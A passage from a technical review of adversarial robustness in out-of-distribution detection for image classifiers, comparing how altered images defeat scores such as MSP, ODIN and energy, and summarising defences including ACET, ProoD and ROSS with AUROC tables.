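| MSP | 57.8% | 3.8% | 68.4% | 27.9% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 5.6% | 69.1% | 24.8% |
| Energy score | 55.2% | 3.2% | 72.3% | 20.8% |
| PRO | 74.9% | 19.6% | 82.7% | 54.1% |

Although 3.8% is far below chance, reversing the detector's rule would not solve the problem, because it would then accept unaltered OOD images.

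### Whether temperature made a difference

On CIFAR-10, ODIN's results are within about five points of the MSP's in every column, some higher and some lower. The differences on CIFAR-100 are larger but also mixed. ODIN changes the image as well as the temperature, so these results do not isolate the effect of temperature. They provide no evidence that temperature scaling protects the score, and it cannot do so if an adversarial alteration makes the top logit's lead over every other logit larger than any such lead for a familiar image.

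A different test gives a slightly better view. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, altered familiar images to make the classifier choose a wrong class, without taking the detectors into account. They then tested whether 16 detectors could tell the altered images from the originals. The table gives AUROC, with the maximum logit as a rough stand-in for softmax confidence at a high temperature without ODIN's image step.

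| Familiar data | Attack | MSP | Maximum logit | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Strong | 43.6% | 39.7% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Strong | 27.0% | 24.4% | 17.6% |
| ImageNet | Strong | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weak | 81.1% | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Weak | 85.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet | Weak | 70.5% | 74.2% | 72.6% |

A high temperature seems to help a little against the weak attack and hurt a little against the strong one, where all three scores do worse than chance. Only two detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance worked well against the strong attack. One of them reached 99.95% against it on ImageNet, but only 52.9% against the weak attack. Fort's results suggest that even this success depends on the attack not being designed to fool the detector.

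Some inputs can be altered so that no score computed from the logits detects them. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, altered medical scans and noise to have almost the same features as ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the MSP's AUROC fell to between 50% and 65%. No temperature can separate these inputs from the ImageNet pictures, as is also true of natural inputs whose features overlap.

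### Training for low confidence around outliers

Since rescaling the output doesn't help, most defences change the training. Hein and colleagues tried two such changes. The first adds noise images to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them. The second searches a small neighbourhood of each noise image for the most confident prediction and penalises that instead. The table gives the AUROC of the MSP for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

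| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Low confidence on noise | Low confidence around noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Altered CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |

Neither version made the classifier less accurate. Training on noise alone gave no protection against altered noise, and neither version helped with photographs of new classes. The second version is also slow to train because it repeats the search for every batch, and it doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data. The CIFAR-10 network still became 99.9% confident once the noise was about 45 times too bright, instead of 8 times.

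A defence that survives one attack may fail against a better one. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retested ACET (the second version above) and ATOM, which trains on difficult outliers, and found both much less robust than earlier work had reported. Researchers therefore seek certified bounds, which hold for every possible change up to a given size.

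### Certified bounds on confidence

Meinke and colleagues' detector, ProoD, adds a small second network that estimates the probability q(x) that the input is in-distribution. The final probability of each class is

p(class | x) = q(x) p(class | x, in) + (1 − q(x))/K

where p(class | x, in) comes from an ordinary classifier. That probability can't exceed 1, so if q stays below some value Q for every allowed change to an image, the confidence stays below Q + (1 − Q)/K. With ten classes and Q = 0.2, no allowed change can raise it above 28%.

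The method finds Q by starting with the lowest and highest value each pixel could take and computing the resulting limits layer by layer. A restriction on the signs of the second network's last-layer weights also makes q approach zero far from the training data, so confidence there approaches 1/K. This requires a technical condition, which held in every case the researchers checked. Both guarantees would still hold if a temperature were applied to the ordinary classifier, because they hold for any probabilities that classifier produces.

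The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. No change within this limit can push the detector's AUROC below the guaranteed AUROC. GOOD is an earlier certified method from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). All methods after the first row train on example outliers.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
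|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Low confidence on outliers | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD loses almost no accuracy, but its guarantee is only slightly better than chance and drops to 19.7% when CIFAR-100 is the familiar data. ProoD does not protect familiar images from changes that lower their scores. No method the researchers tested, including ProoD, gave a useful guarantee for FPR95.

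*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) derives certificates in a different way, by adding random noise to the input. This works with any classifier and needs no special training. The certificates apply to changes limited in overall size instead of changes limited at each pixel.

### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree on whether a robust detector should flag an altered familiar image. Lorenz and colleagues think it should, while *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating such images as OOD. It proposes a training method meant to keep detection stable when familiar or OOD images have been altered.

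Such training still worsens detection on unaltered images. *RODEO* (2025), which trains on altered images and generated outliers, raised AUROC under a strong attack from 0% to 37.8% in one OOD test but lowered it on unaltered images from 83.0% to 75.6%. In another test, AUROC rose from 0% to 29.0% under attack and fell from 71.2% to 61.5% on unaltered images.

Stoica and colleagues' method, ROSS, needs no retraining. It scores 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median, and adds a bonus if the median is high and the scores vary little. Applied to the MSP on CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 3.8% to 52.7% when changes of up to 8/255 had raised the scores of OOD images, and from 27.9% to 52.3% when they had lowered those of in-distribution images. These gains are large, but they only bring the detector back to about chance. On CIFAR-100, both figures stayed below 40%.

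On unaltered CIFAR-10 benchmarks, ROSS with the MSP averages 84.2%, compared with 89.8% for the plain MSP in the OpenOOD results. The amount of noise controls the trade-off between performance on unaltered images and on images altered to mislead the detector. With a generalised entropy score as the base, a low noise level gave an AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered images but 18.9% on images altered by up to 8/255 to raise their OOD scores. The higher level that Stoica and colleagues chose gave 84.7% and 54.3%, and a still higher level gave 58.8% and 50.5%.
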